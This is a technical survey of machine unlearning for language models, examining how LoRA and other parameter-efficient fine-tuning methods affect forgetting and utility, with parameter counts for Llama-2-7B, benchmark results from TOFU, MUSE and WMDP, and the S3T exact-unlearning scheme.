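# How parameter-efficient fine-tuning affects machine unlearning, and how many parameters must be trainable

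## Unlearning, adapters and how trainable parameters are counted

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data or knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a model further while keeping most of its parameters frozen and changing only a few existing or newly added ones. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training sets. Most unlearning of large language models is done by fine-tuning the finished model to forget. Full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change, takes a lot of computation when there are billions of weights, so many researchers unlearn with small trainable modules instead.

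Researchers disagree about how parameter-efficient fine-tuning affects unlearning. Some argue that freezing most of the model protects everything it should keep. Others argue that a small trainable module has too little capacity to remove anything properly. Still others argue that the number of trainable parameters matters less than the training objective and how the module is initialized.

### Why make a model forget

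Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people request the deletion of their data, and language models can memorise personal details and repeat them word for word. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, give the example of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would rather a chatbot did not answer questions about them. Copyright holders have also complained, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. Regulators have acted too. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, though a court later overturned the decision (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*).

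Unlearning can also target hazardous knowledge, which could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Developers mostly train models to refuse requests for such help, but users keep finding prompts that get round the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that even then, a model without the knowledge has nothing dangerous to reveal. They acknowledge that defenders need much of the same knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, and suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and an unrestricted one to approved researchers.

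The forget set is the data to remove, or the texts that represent the knowledge to remove. The retain set is the data or abilities to keep. The retrained model is trained from the start without the forget set, and unlearning is judged against it. Exact unlearning guarantees a result that matches the retrained model. Because training involves chance (in the order of the examples, for instance), two retraining runs would not produce identical weights. Xu and colleagues therefore define exactness as equality between the probability distribution over weights that unlearning produces and the one that retraining produces. Agreement on a list of test prompts, however long, is not enough to meet this definition.

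Retraining meets the definition trivially, but retraining a large language model for every request is too expensive. Most work on such models therefore studies approximate unlearning, which changes the trained model to behave roughly like the retrained one but does not guarantee that it will.

Hazardous knowledge lacks even the standard of a retrained model. A model may have learned virology from thousands of documents that no one has listed, so no one can say exactly which documents to leave out of retraining. Success then has to be defined more weakly, usually as a low score on a test of the subject. A change that only suppresses the knowledge, leaving it recoverable from the weights, can also produce a low score.

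### Loss functions for forgetting

Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, the average of $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the training examples. Write $L_F(\theta)$ for this loss on the forget set and $L_R(\theta)$ for the loss on the retain set. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. It raises $L_F$, which amounts to minimising

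$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = -L_F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The reasoning is that training on the forget set pushed the weights one way, so pushing them the other way should approximately undo it. But this objective has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability can fall indefinitely. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show for a simple classifier that the gradient on an example does not shrink once the model has stopped predicting it, so each further step does about as much damage as the last. In their language-model experiments, the model soon loses all its general abilities and outputs gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

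Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GD}}(\theta) = -L_F(\theta) + L_R(\theta).$$

In Maini and colleagues' version, each forget example is paired with one randomly drawn retain example, so compute grows with the size of the forget set rather than the retain set. The extra term penalises worse performance on the retain set but does not bound the forgetting term from below.

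Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, does supply a floor. It borrows from preference training, where a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats every forget-set answer as rejected and drops the preferred half of the pair. With $p_0$ for the original model's probabilities and a positive constant $\beta$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

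This loss can never fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent with each example weighted by $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$, where $\rho$ is the ratio $p_\theta/p_0$. The weight equals 1 at the start, when the two models agree, and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely, so examples that the model has already forgotten gradually stop affecting the update. The weight shrinks more slowly when $\beta$ is smaller. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, an answer whose probability has fallen to a millionth of its original value still has a weight of about 0.4. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, in their simplified setting, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. In practice, researchers often add the retain loss to NPO as well.

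Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. It trains the weights so that activations on forget texts move towards a fixed random vector, while activations on retain texts stay close to the original model's.

### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Three benchmarks recur throughout the literature, and they do not measure the same thing.

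TOFU, from Maini and colleagues, consists of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers that GPT-4 wrote. Since the authors do not exist, no model can have learned about them beforehand. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 200 and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%). Producing a retrained model for comparison takes little compute, because the experimenter only has to fine-tune the same starting model on the remaining authors. A limitation is that the facts are added late, in a short round of fine-tuning, whereas most facts that people want removed from real models entered during the original training.

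TOFU's score for forgetting, called forget quality, is based on the truth ratio. For each forget-set question, this ratio divides the average probability of five false answers by the probability of a paraphrased true answer, after adjusting for length. The ratio is small when the model knows the true answer. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, applied to the truth ratios of the unlearned model and those of the retrained model. A high value means the test detects no difference between the two models. Maini and colleagues take 0.05 as the threshold, and none of their four baseline methods reached it when forgetting 1% of the authors. Forget quality has faults of its own, but it correctly uses the retrained model as the point of comparison.

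The benchmark's other measure is model utility, which keeps a model from doing well by answering "I don't know" to everything. It is the harmonic mean of nine scores, obtained by applying three metrics (the probability of the right answer, the overlap of the model's answer with it, and the truth ratio) to three sets of questions (about the remaining fictitious authors, real authors, and facts about the world). A single low score greatly reduces a harmonic mean. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

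In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) use real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. They start from what the people involved would want. Someone who asks for removal wants the model not to reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was ever in the training data. A company running the model wants the model's other abilities to stay intact, and wants a method that can handle large requests and successive ones. Requests must be handled in succession because GDPR sets a 30-day limit, so a company that receives two deletion requests 31 days apart cannot wait and handle them together.

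One of MUSE's six criteria is privacy. An outsider can often guess whether a text was in the training data from the model's loss on it, because models predict text they were trained on unusually well. Too little unlearning leaves the loss unusually low and too much makes it unusually high, and either can reveal that the text was in the training data. MUSE therefore compares how well such guessing works on the unlearned model and on the retrained one, and the ideal difference is zero. Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters, and only one avoided severe leakage.

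WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests hazardous knowledge with four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The released set has 3,668 questions, as *Exploration Hacking* (2026) notes (an earlier draft had 4,157). Guessing scores 25%, so unlearning aims to lower accuracy to about that level without changing accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Li and colleagues presented the benchmark together with an early version of RMU. On Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, RMU cut accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. There is no retrained model to compare with, and the questions deliberately test proxies for dangerous knowledge, since publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would defeat the benchmark's purpose. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses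 WMDP's domain papers as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set, with RMU as its baseline.

### Ways to train few parameters

PEFT methods differ in where they put the trainable numbers.

Many parameter-efficient methods add new modules to the model. A bottleneck adapter is a small network, narrow in the middle, that sits between existing layers and processes their output. Soft prompts are trainable vectors that take up places in the input as if they were words; prefix tuning is a well-known variety. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *LoRA* that bottleneck adapters slowed GPT-2 medium by 20 to 30% on single short inputs, and that soft prompts leave less space for the actual input. Their method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), avoids both problems by placing new matrices alongside the existing ones. Researchers often call LoRA modules adapters too, and here the word covers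 any small trainable module added to a frozen model.

Other methods add no weights and train only some of the existing ones. These can be whole layers, such as the last two, or only the bias terms, which are the constants that a network adds after each multiplication. RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, has about 0.1 million bias terms. A method can also use a mask, which is a list of individual weights scattered through the network that training may change. The early version of RMU is one of these methods, since Li and colleagues found that updating three adjacent layers was enough.

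Other methods train small modules that stay outside the model. One design trains a helper network and combines its output scores with those of the main model. Another trains a detector that recognises prompts about the forgotten subject and switches on a special response. Neither design changes the main model's weights, so anyone who obtains those weights without the module has the original model, including the knowledge it was supposed to forget. Any claim of removal therefore applies to the whole system, not to the weights.

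### LoRA and the count for Llama-2-7B

A language model consists largely of weight matrices. Take one of them, $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA freezes it and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k}.$$

The number $r$ is the rank, the number of independent directions in which the correction can act, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. (Many texts omit the scale and write $W + BA$.) Standard practice is to fill $A$ with random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so the product is zero and training begins from exactly the original model. The first step changes only $B$, because the gradient for $A$ is multiplied by $B$, which is still zero. The first correction can therefore respond only to the $r$ input directions that the random rows of $A$ pick out. After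 training, one can add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W$ and discard the adapter, so LoRA adds no computation at run time. On many ordinary tasks, LoRA performs nearly as well as full fine-tuning.

The matrix $B$ has $dr$ entries and $A$ has $rk$, so LoRA trains $r(d+k)$ parameters where full fine-tuning would train $dk$. For a whole model one adds up the matrices. Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta that many unlearning experiments use, makes a convenient example. Hugging Face's *Llama-2-7b-chat-hf / config.json*, the settings file for its chat version, gives a hidden size of 4,096, an MLP size of 11,008 and 32 layers. The MLP is the part of each layer that follows the attention mechanism. Every layer has four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 (query, key, value and output) and three MLP matrices that connect 4,096 dimensions with 11,008. With an adapter on all seven, each unit of rank costs

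$$4 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) + 3 \times (4{,}096 + 11{,}008) = 78{,}080$$

parameters per layer, or 2,498,560 over 32 layers. Rank 8 thus trains 19,988,480 parameters. The whole model has about 6.74 billion, so the trainable fraction, the number of trainable parameters divided by the number in the whole model, is 0.30%. Rank 64 brings it to 2.4%.

The choice of matrices affects these figures as much as the rank does. Some experimenters adapt only the query and value matrices. For Llama-2-7B, *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) counts 524,288 parameters per unit of rank with this choice, about a fifth of the number with all seven matrices. "Rank 8" can therefore mean 20 million parameters in one experiment and 4.2 million in another on the same model. Changing the model matters less, at least within the Llama family. For Llama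 3.1 8B with all seven matrices, *Turbo Connection* (2026) counts 81,920 parameters per layer for each unit of rank, close to the corresponding figure for Llama-2-7B.

In some variants of LoRA, the number of trainable parameters depends even less on rank. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that freezes the random $A$ and trains only $B$, and another that shares frozen matrices across all layers and trains only scaling vectors. Reported percentages can also mislead. Hugging Face's widely used PEFT library prints the percentage of parameters that are trainable, but this includes any the user has chosen to train besides the adapter. The 0.77% in the library's own example includes a complete output classifier.

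### Parameters trained, parameters changed, rank and size

Unlearning with LoRA can alter a much larger fraction of the model than the fraction that is trainable. Each entry of the product $BA$ depends on a full row of $B$ and a full column of $A$, so the correction generally changes every entry of $W$. An adapter with 20 million parameters can change all 6.48 billion weights in the matrices it covers.

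*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) uses TinyLoRA, an extreme example of the gap between how many parameters are trained and how many weights change. TinyLoRA builds its weight updates from fixed random matrices and the main directions of the original weights, and shares the trainable coefficients across the whole network. In its smallest form, it trains a single coefficient, which changes every attention and MLP matrix.

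| Set-up on Llama-2-7B | Parameters trained | Weights that can change | Highest possible rank of the change to a matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.74 billion | 6.74 billion | 4,096 |
| Three whole layers | 607 million | 607 million | 4,096 |
| LoRA, rank 8, all seven matrices | 20 million | 6.48 billion | 8 |
| LoRA, rank 8, query and value only | 4.2 million | 1.07 billion | 8 |
| TinyLoRA with one coefficient | 1 | 6.48 billion | 2 |

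Rank is separate from both counts. Training only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix involves 4,096 parameters, and the resulting change can have the full rank of 4,096. A rank-one LoRA adapter on the same matrix trains twice as many parameters but can only produce a change of rank one. Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, points out that LoRA stops saving parameters before it can express every possible change. At rank 2,048, LoRA on this matrix already trains as many parameters as full fine-tuning, but it needs rank 4,096 to express every possible change.

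The nominal rank is also only an upper limit. Trained LoRA corrections tend to have a much lower stable rank, a measure that discounts directions in which a matrix barely acts. The parameter count does not determine what a model can fit, either. In one of Ma's experiments, an image classifier had 19,300 trainable parameters in its output layer alone and only 5,000 training images, some with deliberately wrong labels. It still needed an adapter of rank 24 to fit 99% of them.

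The size of the change is a separate property, usually measured by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the difference between new and old weights. Doubling every entry of $B$ doubles the size without changing the number of trained parameters, the set of changed weights or the rank. In practice, the size depends on the scale $\alpha/r$, the learning rate and the length of training. Kulkarni and colleagues give a bound for Adam, the usual optimiser, under which each trained parameter moves by at most about the learning rate per step, or roughly $\eta S$ after $S$ steps at rate $\eta$. Maini and colleagues' settings for forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors come to about 62 steps at a rate of 0.00001, so no trained parameter can have moved by much more than 0.0006.

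For LoRA, the same bound applies to the entries of $A$ and $B$ rather than to the model's weights, and the product of $A$ and $B$ is then scaled by $\alpha/r$. The same learning rate therefore does not produce weight changes of the same size in LoRA and full fine-tuning, and Ma warns that a shared rate can favour whichever method it suits.

The most common experiment in the field varies the rank of a LoRA adapter and measures how forgetting changes. Raising the rank from 8 to 64 with $\alpha$ fixed multiplies both the number of trained parameters and the maximum rank of the update by eight, and cuts the scaling factor $\alpha/r$ to an eighth. The set of weights that can change stays the same. If the model then forgets more or less, any of these three changes could be responsible.

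## The case that training few parameters helps unlearning

The plainest argument for unlearning with an adapter is that it costs less. Supporters also argue that an adapter does less damage to the rest of the model, and that developers can delete data cleanly if the model learned them through adapters in the first place. (Some add that forgetting done through LoRA better survives quantization, the rounding of weights to fewer bits.)

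### Memory and time

Full fine-tuning with Adam holds four numbers in memory for every weight: the weight, its gradient, and two running averages that set the size of the next step. At two bytes per number, the 6.74 billion weights of Llama-2-7B take up 13.5 GB, and the other three numbers take up another 40 GB. LoRA still needs the 13.5 GB of weights because every text passes through them, but they are frozen, so they need no gradients or running averages. A rank-8 adapter on all seven weight matrices in each layer has 20 million parameters, and four numbers for each parameter take up 0.16 GB. The total drops from about 54 GB to under 14 GB, which can determine whether the job fits on one graphics card.

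Almost all of this saving comes from freezing the model. Keeping the adapter small adds little, because even at rank 64 the adapter, its gradients and its averages would together need only 1.3 GB. Saving memory is therefore a good reason to use LoRA, but not a good reason to choose rank 8 over rank 64.

LoRA reduces memory use more than training time. For each token, a weight matrix with $N$ entries requires about $2N$ arithmetic operations in the forward pass. The backward pass takes another $2N$ to carry the gradient back to the layer below and $2N$ more to compute the gradient for the matrix. Freezing the matrix removes only this last step, so the work per token falls by about a third. Most activations still have to stay in memory, because the gradient for $A$ depends on the input to each adapted matrix. With long texts or large batches, the activations can take up more memory than the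 weights.

In *LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), LoRA saves computation mostly by using less data, which full fine-tuning could do too. The paper claims a saving of about an order of magnitude, but its estimate compares LoRA on a small forget set with full fine-tuning on an entire dataset for more epochs (passes through the data). It acknowledges that passes through the frozen model still account for most of the computation in each LoRA step.

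Measured runtimes are scarcer than estimates, but Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) report a small test in an appendix to *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*. They made GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters, forget 32 memorised passages, with and without a rank-32 LoRA adapter. LoRA cut the runtime of gradient ascent by 42% and that of selective gradient ascent, their variant that focuses on the passages the model remembers best, by 49%. Task arithmetic, which trains a copy of the model on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting weight change, became 8% slower. Both savings exceed the one-third reduction expected from calculation. Gradient ascent in these experiments runs until average memorisation falls to the level of unseen text, so the LoRA runs may also have needed fewer steps.

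The effects on quality were mixed. With gradient ascent, LoRA raised the model's score on dialogue tasks from 2.85 to 7.39 and reduced the number of extractable passages from 9 to 7, but accuracy on classification tasks fell from 41.6% to 36.1%. With selective gradient ascent, LoRA again improved dialogue, but the average number of extractable passages across several forget sets rose from 3.2 to 5.0. LoRA did not improve task arithmetic on any of these measures. These results come from one small model and one LoRA rank, which is not enough to settle the question. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou expected the effects of parameter-efficient methods on unlearning to be nuanced and called for a separate, comprehensive investigation.

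### The original model as a built-in reference

LoRA also saves memory in a way that is particularly useful for unlearning. Several unlearning losses compare the current model with the original one, so the program needs both. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a second copy takes about 14 GB. LoRA keeps the original weights frozen beneath the adapter, so the program can switch the adapter off, run a text through the original weights to get their probabilities, and switch the adapter on again. This requires an extra forward pass but no second copy.

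Bronec and Helcl (2025), in *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, built their entry to an unlearning competition around this trick. The organisers supplied versions of OLMo, an open language model, that they had trained to remember invented biographies, creative texts and some real documents. Contestants had to remove part of this material and keep the rest. Bronec and Helcl trained a rank-5 adapter on the loss

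$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} + \gamma L_R + \delta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right].$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's predictions on the retain set have moved from the original model's.

NPO alone doesn't need the trick. It uses the original model's probability for only one token at each position of the forget set, and the program can compute and store these probabilities in advance. The KL term uses the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position. For Llama-2-7B, this would require storing 32,000 numbers per token of text, so computing them on demand is far more practical.

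The KL term slowed forgetting but made the result depend less on when training stopped. Bronec and Helcl's main score averages performance on the task, resistance to guesses about which texts were in the training data, and MMLU accuracy. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the score without the KL term fell from 0.516 after 10 epochs to 0.429 after 20. With the term at full weight ($\delta = 1$), it rose from 0.327 to 0.507. The organisers' baselines scored 0.188 with NPO and 0.243 with gradient difference. The entry's official ranking for this model is uninformative because an error in the submission script stopped training after three epochs. Bronec and Helcl show that NPO can work through a small adapter, but they ran no full fine-tuning of their own, so it remains unclear whether NPO works better with an adapter than with full fine-tuning.

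Anyone who receives the adapter as a separate file can also turn it off and recover the original model, so developers have to merge the adapter into the weights before they release an unlearned model.

### Damage to the rest of the model

Gradient ascent can ruin a model, and with full fine-tuning it can change every weight in any direction. An adapter of rank $r$ can change each matrix in only $r$ directions, so supporters expect it to preserve more of the original model. Liu and colleagues describe LoRA as projecting the full gradient onto a low-rank subspace. Unrelated abilities may depend on directions outside that subspace, which the adapter does not change.

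The mathematics of a single training step partly supports this. Let $G$ be the gradient that full fine-tuning would apply to $W$, and leave out the scale $\alpha/r$. A step at learning rate $\eta$ changes $B$ by $-\eta GA^\top$ and $A$ by $-\eta B^\top G$, so to first order the change in the weight matrix is

$$\Delta W \approx -\eta\left(GA^\top A + BB^\top G\right).$$

$A^\top A$ keeps only the part of the gradient that responds to the $r$ input directions in the rows of $A$, and $BB^\top$ keeps only the part that acts on the $r$ output directions in the columns of $B$. LoRA discards the rest of the gradient, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the discarded part is the part that would have harmed useful abilities. Under standard initialization, the rows of $A$ start out random and unrelated to the retain set. Experiments are needed to determine whether the restriction protects useful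 abilities more than it obstructs forgetting.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, provide the widest set of comparisons. They tested nine unlearning losses on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, using both full fine-tuning and rank-8 LoRA. Their version of model utility adds checks for repetitive text, changed meaning and factual errors to TOFU's metrics. They measure forgetting with forget efficacy, which is one minus the average of five scores on the forget set. A higher value means that the model reproduces less of the forgotten material. Unlike forget quality, forget efficacy does not require a retrained model for comparison.

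Six of the nine losses gave these results when forgetting 5% of the authors:

| Loss | Utility, full | Utility, LoRA | Forget efficacy, full | Forget efficacy, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Preference for refusals, with retain loss | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Training on "I don't know", with retain loss | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
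| Training on "I don't know", with a penalty for refusing retain questions | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Training towards random guessing, with retain loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Full fine-tuning destroyed the model's utility with gradient difference and two of the refusal losses, while LoRA preserved much of it. The losses in the last two rows, which Yuan and colleagues designed, already kept utility high under full fine-tuning, and LoRA made almost no difference to them.

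Yuan and colleagues conclude that LoRA better preserves utility and may slightly reduce forgetting in some cases, but some of the reductions were large. Nine losses and three sizes of forget set give 27 comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning. LoRA had the higher utility in 15 of them, and in all 15 it also forgot less. When forgetting 10% of the authors, LoRA lowered the forget efficacy of the preference-for-refusals loss from 0.80 to 0.40. When forgetting only 1%, it lowered the utility of gradient difference from 0.67 to 0.50 and of NPO from 0.64 to 0.53, even though full fine-tuning had not collapsed there.

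Yuan and colleagues also tuned the two methods unequally. For full fine-tuning, they used only the original benchmark's learning rate, 0.00001. For LoRA, they tried four rates and reported the one with the best balance between utility and forgetting. A utility of exactly zero suggests that training went too far. A lower rate or an earlier stop might have preserved utility in the full fine-tuning runs as well, perhaps also with less forgetting.

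Their experiment on real people is more favourable to LoRA. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to forget 20 people it had learned about in its original training. This time they tuned most of the full fine-tuning runs too, over three learning rates and two training lengths. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA raised the average score on five tests of general ability for eight of the nine losses, and forget efficacy never changed by more than 0.05. With gradient difference, for example, the average rose from 0.37 to 0.47 while forget efficacy stayed at 0.90. Much of that gain came from arithmetic problems, where accuracy rose from 27% to 70%.

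The exception was gradient ascent with a KL term on the retain set. With LoRA, its average fell from 0.31 to 0.28, and its arithmetic accuracy dropped from 24% to 1%.

Knowledge about other people, which most closely resembles the forgotten material, benefited much less from LoRA. LoRA clearly improved the score only with gradient difference, from 0.24 to 0.41. With the other losses, the score stayed about the same or fell. Three of the refusal losses scored zero with and without LoRA, because the model refused to answer questions about people it should have remembered. In this experiment, LoRA fairly reliably protected abilities far from the forget set, such as arithmetic, but not the knowledge closest to it.

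In *LoRA Unlearns More and Retains More (Student Abstract)*, Mittal (2025) removed one of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from two image classifiers. These were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes image patches with attention. Mittal trained each model further on the nine remaining classes instead of using gradient ascent. The proposed method, PruneLoRA, first prunes half of the weights in selected layers and then trains a LoRA adapter.

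After 10 epochs on ResNet-50, full fine-tuning misclassified every image of the forgotten class and reached 91.4% test accuracy on the other classes. PruneLoRA misclassified 99.98% of the forgotten class and reached 95.4% on the others, close to the retrained model's 96.7%. On the ViT, both methods misclassified the whole forgotten class, and PruneLoRA's accuracy on the others was 85.3%, compared with 79.9% for full fine-tuning. LoRA without pruning was about as accurate as PruneLoRA on the ViT's other classes, but it correctly classified 4.4% of the forgotten images, down from 12.3% at 5 epochs.

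On ResNet-50, PruneLoRA cut the time per epoch only from 137 to 122 seconds and memory from 6.9 to 5.5 GB. Pruning followed by full fine-tuning used even less memory, 4.2 GB. PruneLoRA saved much more on the ViT, cutting time per epoch from 132 to 48 seconds and memory from 3.2 to 0.7 GB. Mittal had put the ViT's adapter only in the last attention layer, so the backward pass could stop there instead of running through the whole network. Freezing the same early layers and fully training the later ones would save much of the same time.

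All of Mittal's runs used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, which was probably too high for full fine-tuning and so made the comparison unfair. After 10 epochs of full fine-tuning on the remaining classes, the ViT classified only 86.8% of those same training images correctly, compared with 96.9% for the retrained model. Training directly on images should not leave a model so much worse at classifying them. Mittal also tried several positions for the adapter in the ViT before choosing one, but describes no comparable search for full fine-tuning. The experiment shows that LoRA tolerates a high learning rate, which is useful in practice, but it does not show that well-tuned full fine-tuning would do more damage.

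LUNE appears to have the clearest advantage over full fine-tuning. It trains a LoRA adapter on false answers, such as "The capital of France is Lyon", so that they replace the true ones. In Liu and colleagues' tests on four datasets, LUNE scored better than full fine-tuning on every measure. On RWKU, a benchmark of real-world facts, 88.5% of prompts no longer produced the forgotten answer after LUNE, compared with 85.1% after full fine-tuning. LUNE also kept 93.7% of general performance, compared with 89.4%. On TOFU, LUNE removed the forgotten answer for 89.0% of prompts and kept 94.4% of general performance, compared with 86.4% and 89.9% for full fine-tuning.

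On RWKU, an attacker guessing whether a text was in the training data also scored lower with LUNE (18.8% compared with 27.8%), which Liu and colleagues count as better. But on a balanced yes-or-no question, an attacker who is right far less than half the time could reverse each guess and be right most of the time, so such low scores are hard to interpret as privacy.

Liu and colleagues describe careful tuning for LUNE. They picked rank 16 after a sweep over ranks, and stopped training early on the basis of held-out examples, with a limit on how much general performance could fall. They describe no such tuning for the full fine-tuning arm. Fortunately, they also tested an older method that trains on negative examples, with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, and tried to keep everything else the same. This isolates the adapter much better, and the result goes the other way:

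| Dataset | Forgetting success, full | Forgetting success, LoRA | General performance kept, full | General performance kept, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDU-RELAT (invented family relations) | 91.6% | 89.3% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| RWKU (real-world facts) | 85.0% | 83.7% | 89.5% | 88.6% |
| KnowUnDo (private facts) | 88.9% | 87.4% | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| TOFU | 85.7% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 90.3% |

LoRA was slightly worse throughout, even at preserving general performance, its supposed strength. The comparison may somewhat understate LoRA's performance, since identical settings need not suit both arms. But it suggests that most of LUNE's advantage comes from its false answers and its tuning. Liu and colleagues give much the same explanation for LUNE's lead over the LoRA version of the older method.

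These experiments moderately support the claim that LoRA limits damage. At a fixed learning rate, LoRA often prevents the complete collapse that an aggressive loss causes under full fine-tuning. There is less evidence that LoRA preserves more at the same level of forgetting, and the strongest comes from Yuan and colleagues' experiment on unlearning facts about real people.

### Deleting data that the model learned through adapters

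The adapters discussed so far are added to remove knowledge from a model that has already learned it. Adapters can also help if they were used to learn the data in the first place. Suppose a company freezes a public model and trains adapters on its customers' records. Everything the system has learned from those records is then in the adapters, so discarding them deletes all of it with certainty. The remaining problem is to delete what was learned from one customer's records without losing what was learned from everyone else's.

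*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for this called S3T (sequence-aware sharded sliced training). S3T builds on SISA, an older exact unlearning framework that divides the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers. Each record can therefore affect only the model for its own shard. SISA also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves a copy of the model after each. To delete a record from the fourth slice, the developer goes back to the copy saved after the third and retrains from there.

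S3T keeps the shards and slices but assigns the slices to different layers or groups of layers in one adapted model. For a shard with four slices, the developer first trains the LoRA module in the top layer on slice 1 alone, then freezes it and trains the module in the layer below on slices 1 and 2. The third module trains on slices 1 to 3, and the fourth on all four. The first two modules therefore contain no information from slices 3 and 4.

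Deletion requires no training. If a customer's record is in slice 3, the developer switches off the third and fourth modules and keeps the first two. The resulting model is the same as if training had stopped after slice 2, so the deleted record has no influence on it. However, the model also loses everything else it learned from slices 3 and 4.

A deletion from slice 1 would be worse, because every module depends on it. S3T therefore trains several versions of each shard's model before deployment, with the slices in different orders. Rotating four slices gives the orders 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the fourth version still has working modules for slices 2, 3 and 4. If the next deletion is from slice 2, the third version can still use slices 3 and 4. The developer has to retrain from scratch only when no shard has a usable version left. If some customers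 are more likely to request deletion, a matching algorithm chooses orders that put their slices later.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues work out how many requests such a system can absorb. With $m$ shards, $L$ slices per shard and $B$ orders, the expected number of deletions before complete retraining grows in proportion to

$$mL\log\big(m\min(B, L)\big),$$

compared with $mL\log m$ for SISA when SISA falls back on its saved copies without retraining. More than $L$ orders do not improve this number, so nobody needs to train all $L!$ possible ones. Extra orders can still help the system keep a better model for longer.

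In one simulation with 5 shards, 32 slices and 8 orders, S3T handled 1.6 times as many requests as SISA. On CIFAR-10, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T to process 1,000 requests, and retraining after every request took 25 times as long. These times cover only the handling of deletions, and the developer must also train the extra versions beforehand. Training in slices did little harm to accuracy. After instruction tuning, in which a model learns to follow requests, Llama-2-7B scored 43.6% on MMLU with S3T and 43.3% with ordinary training on all the data. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it scored 43.0% with S3T and 46.3% with ordinary training.

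S3T's guarantee depends on keeping each slice's influence in modules that the developer can switch off, not on how many parameters each module has. Small modules make the system practical because the versions can share one frozen model and each stores only its own adapters.

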